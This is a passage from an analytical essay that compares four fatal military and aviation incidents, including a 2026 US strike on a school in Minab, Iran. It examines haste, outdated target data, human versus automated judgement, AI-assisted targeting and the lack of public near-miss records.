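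Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the US military violated its duty to take all feasible precautions, even if it hit a school by mistake. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House rejected it. Individual responsibility depends largely on recklessness. An officer who overrode a specific warning about the building would be more likely to be held responsible than one who trusted a file that nobody had marked as old. Amnesty International has also raised the question of recklessness, and has called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

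Air Force Times links the strike to cuts in staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, including Central Command's casualty assessment team, which shrank from ten people to one. The cuts may have weakened the checks, but no published evidence shows that anyone whose job was cut would have reviewed this target.

### Whether the building imposed any haste

The school was a fixed building, so the planners didn't need to hurry. It had stood behind its own wall for about ten years and would still have been there a week later. The planners also knew that a war might be coming, since the United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours preparing target lists.

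The best military argument for haste is surprise. An attacker who hits many sites at once gives the enemy no time to move boats and missiles out of a naval base. That is a reason to strike the base in the first hours, but not to include a building whose file was years out of date. The US government also chose the day the war began. If each check took 30 minutes, 13 analysts could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets against recent pictures in one working week. The real list was probably longer, and the Post's sources say the hundreds of sites planners added in the last weeks may have overwhelmed the staff. Commanders could still have postponed strikes on any targets the analysts had not checked.

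On the available evidence, the hurry came from the pace chosen for the campaign. CNN's sources describe a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. An unpublished record could change this conclusion, for instance if it showed that intelligence had reported an imminent threat from that building.

### The four cases compared

The Patriot column covers the Tornado, and the Minab column relies partly on anonymous sources.

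| | *Vincennes* | Patriot | Überlingen | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct track, plus a military code from another aircraft | No transponder reply | Correct | Outdated |
| Machine | Worked as designed | Wrong classification | Correct instructions | Maven's part unknown |
| Display | Hid whether the aircraft was climbing | Not a main finding | Controller's visual alert off | Reportedly warned of old data |
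| Operator | Reported a false descent | Accepted the classification | Controller late; one crew overruled TCAS | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Organisation | Chose to pursue gunboats | Broad criteria; training to trust the system | One controller; unclear rules | Target file not updated |
| Time to decide | Under 4 minutes | About 1 minute | 43 seconds from the controller's first instruction | Days or more |
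| Source of haste | Supposed attacker; busy crew | Supposed missile | Closing speed | Chosen pace, on present evidence |

Only the two aircraft over Überlingen faced a real deadline, because they were about to collide. Flight 655 and the Tornado threatened nobody, and the crews who shot them down were hurrying because they had already misidentified them as threats. Faster weapons would not have helped, but if the crews had identified the aircraft correctly, they would not have had to decide whether to fire.

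These accidents show that neither "let a human decide" nor "trust the computer" is a good general rule. The passengers over Überlingen would probably have lived if both crews had followed their collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and so would those on Flight 655 if the *Vincennes* crew had believed their system's data. The Tornado's crew died because people trusted Patriot's classification of the aircraft. TCAS should take priority over a controller because it uses replies from the other aircraft, while the controller may be looking elsewhere. Patriot's software inferred what an object was from how it moved, but the people who had planned the Tornado's flight knew what it was.

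Better information existed nearby in all four cases. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a frigate close to the *Vincennes*, judged that the airliner was not a threat. Coalition air planners knew that British jets were returning to Kuwait, the Karlsruhe controllers saw the two aircraft converging, and the school in Minab had a website. A second, independent source is therefore more valuable than a second look at the same screen, provided its information can reach the decision-maker in time.

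### Errors that nobody investigates

Inquiries give a distorted picture of how often delegation fails, because governments usually order them only after people have died. Suppose software proposes 50 unlawful targets to one headquarters and two to another. If reviewers at the first catch 49 and those at the second catch one, each headquarters makes one fatal mistake and faces one inquiry. Judged by inquiries alone, the two would look equally careful, even though the first caught 98 percent of the errors and the second caught only half.

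Minor errors also go unnoticed. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that an analyst has labelled an arms depot, the attacker may count it as a success. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies current practice can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

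Successes get little scrutiny too. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. This may well have saved crews, but the commander's praise is not the result of an inquiry and does not show how many of the warnings were false.

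Civil aviation investigates errors better than the military does because it also studies near misses. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a command to climb from their collision avoidance system (TCAS). About 100 people were injured, but nobody died. Japanese investigators called for clearer international rules, but they finished their report only in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision. The military has no comparable public record. Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a missile warning as a false alarm became widely known only in the 1990s. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require near-miss reports. If the Pentagon published at least the totals, they could help outsiders estimate how often people catch the machines' errors.
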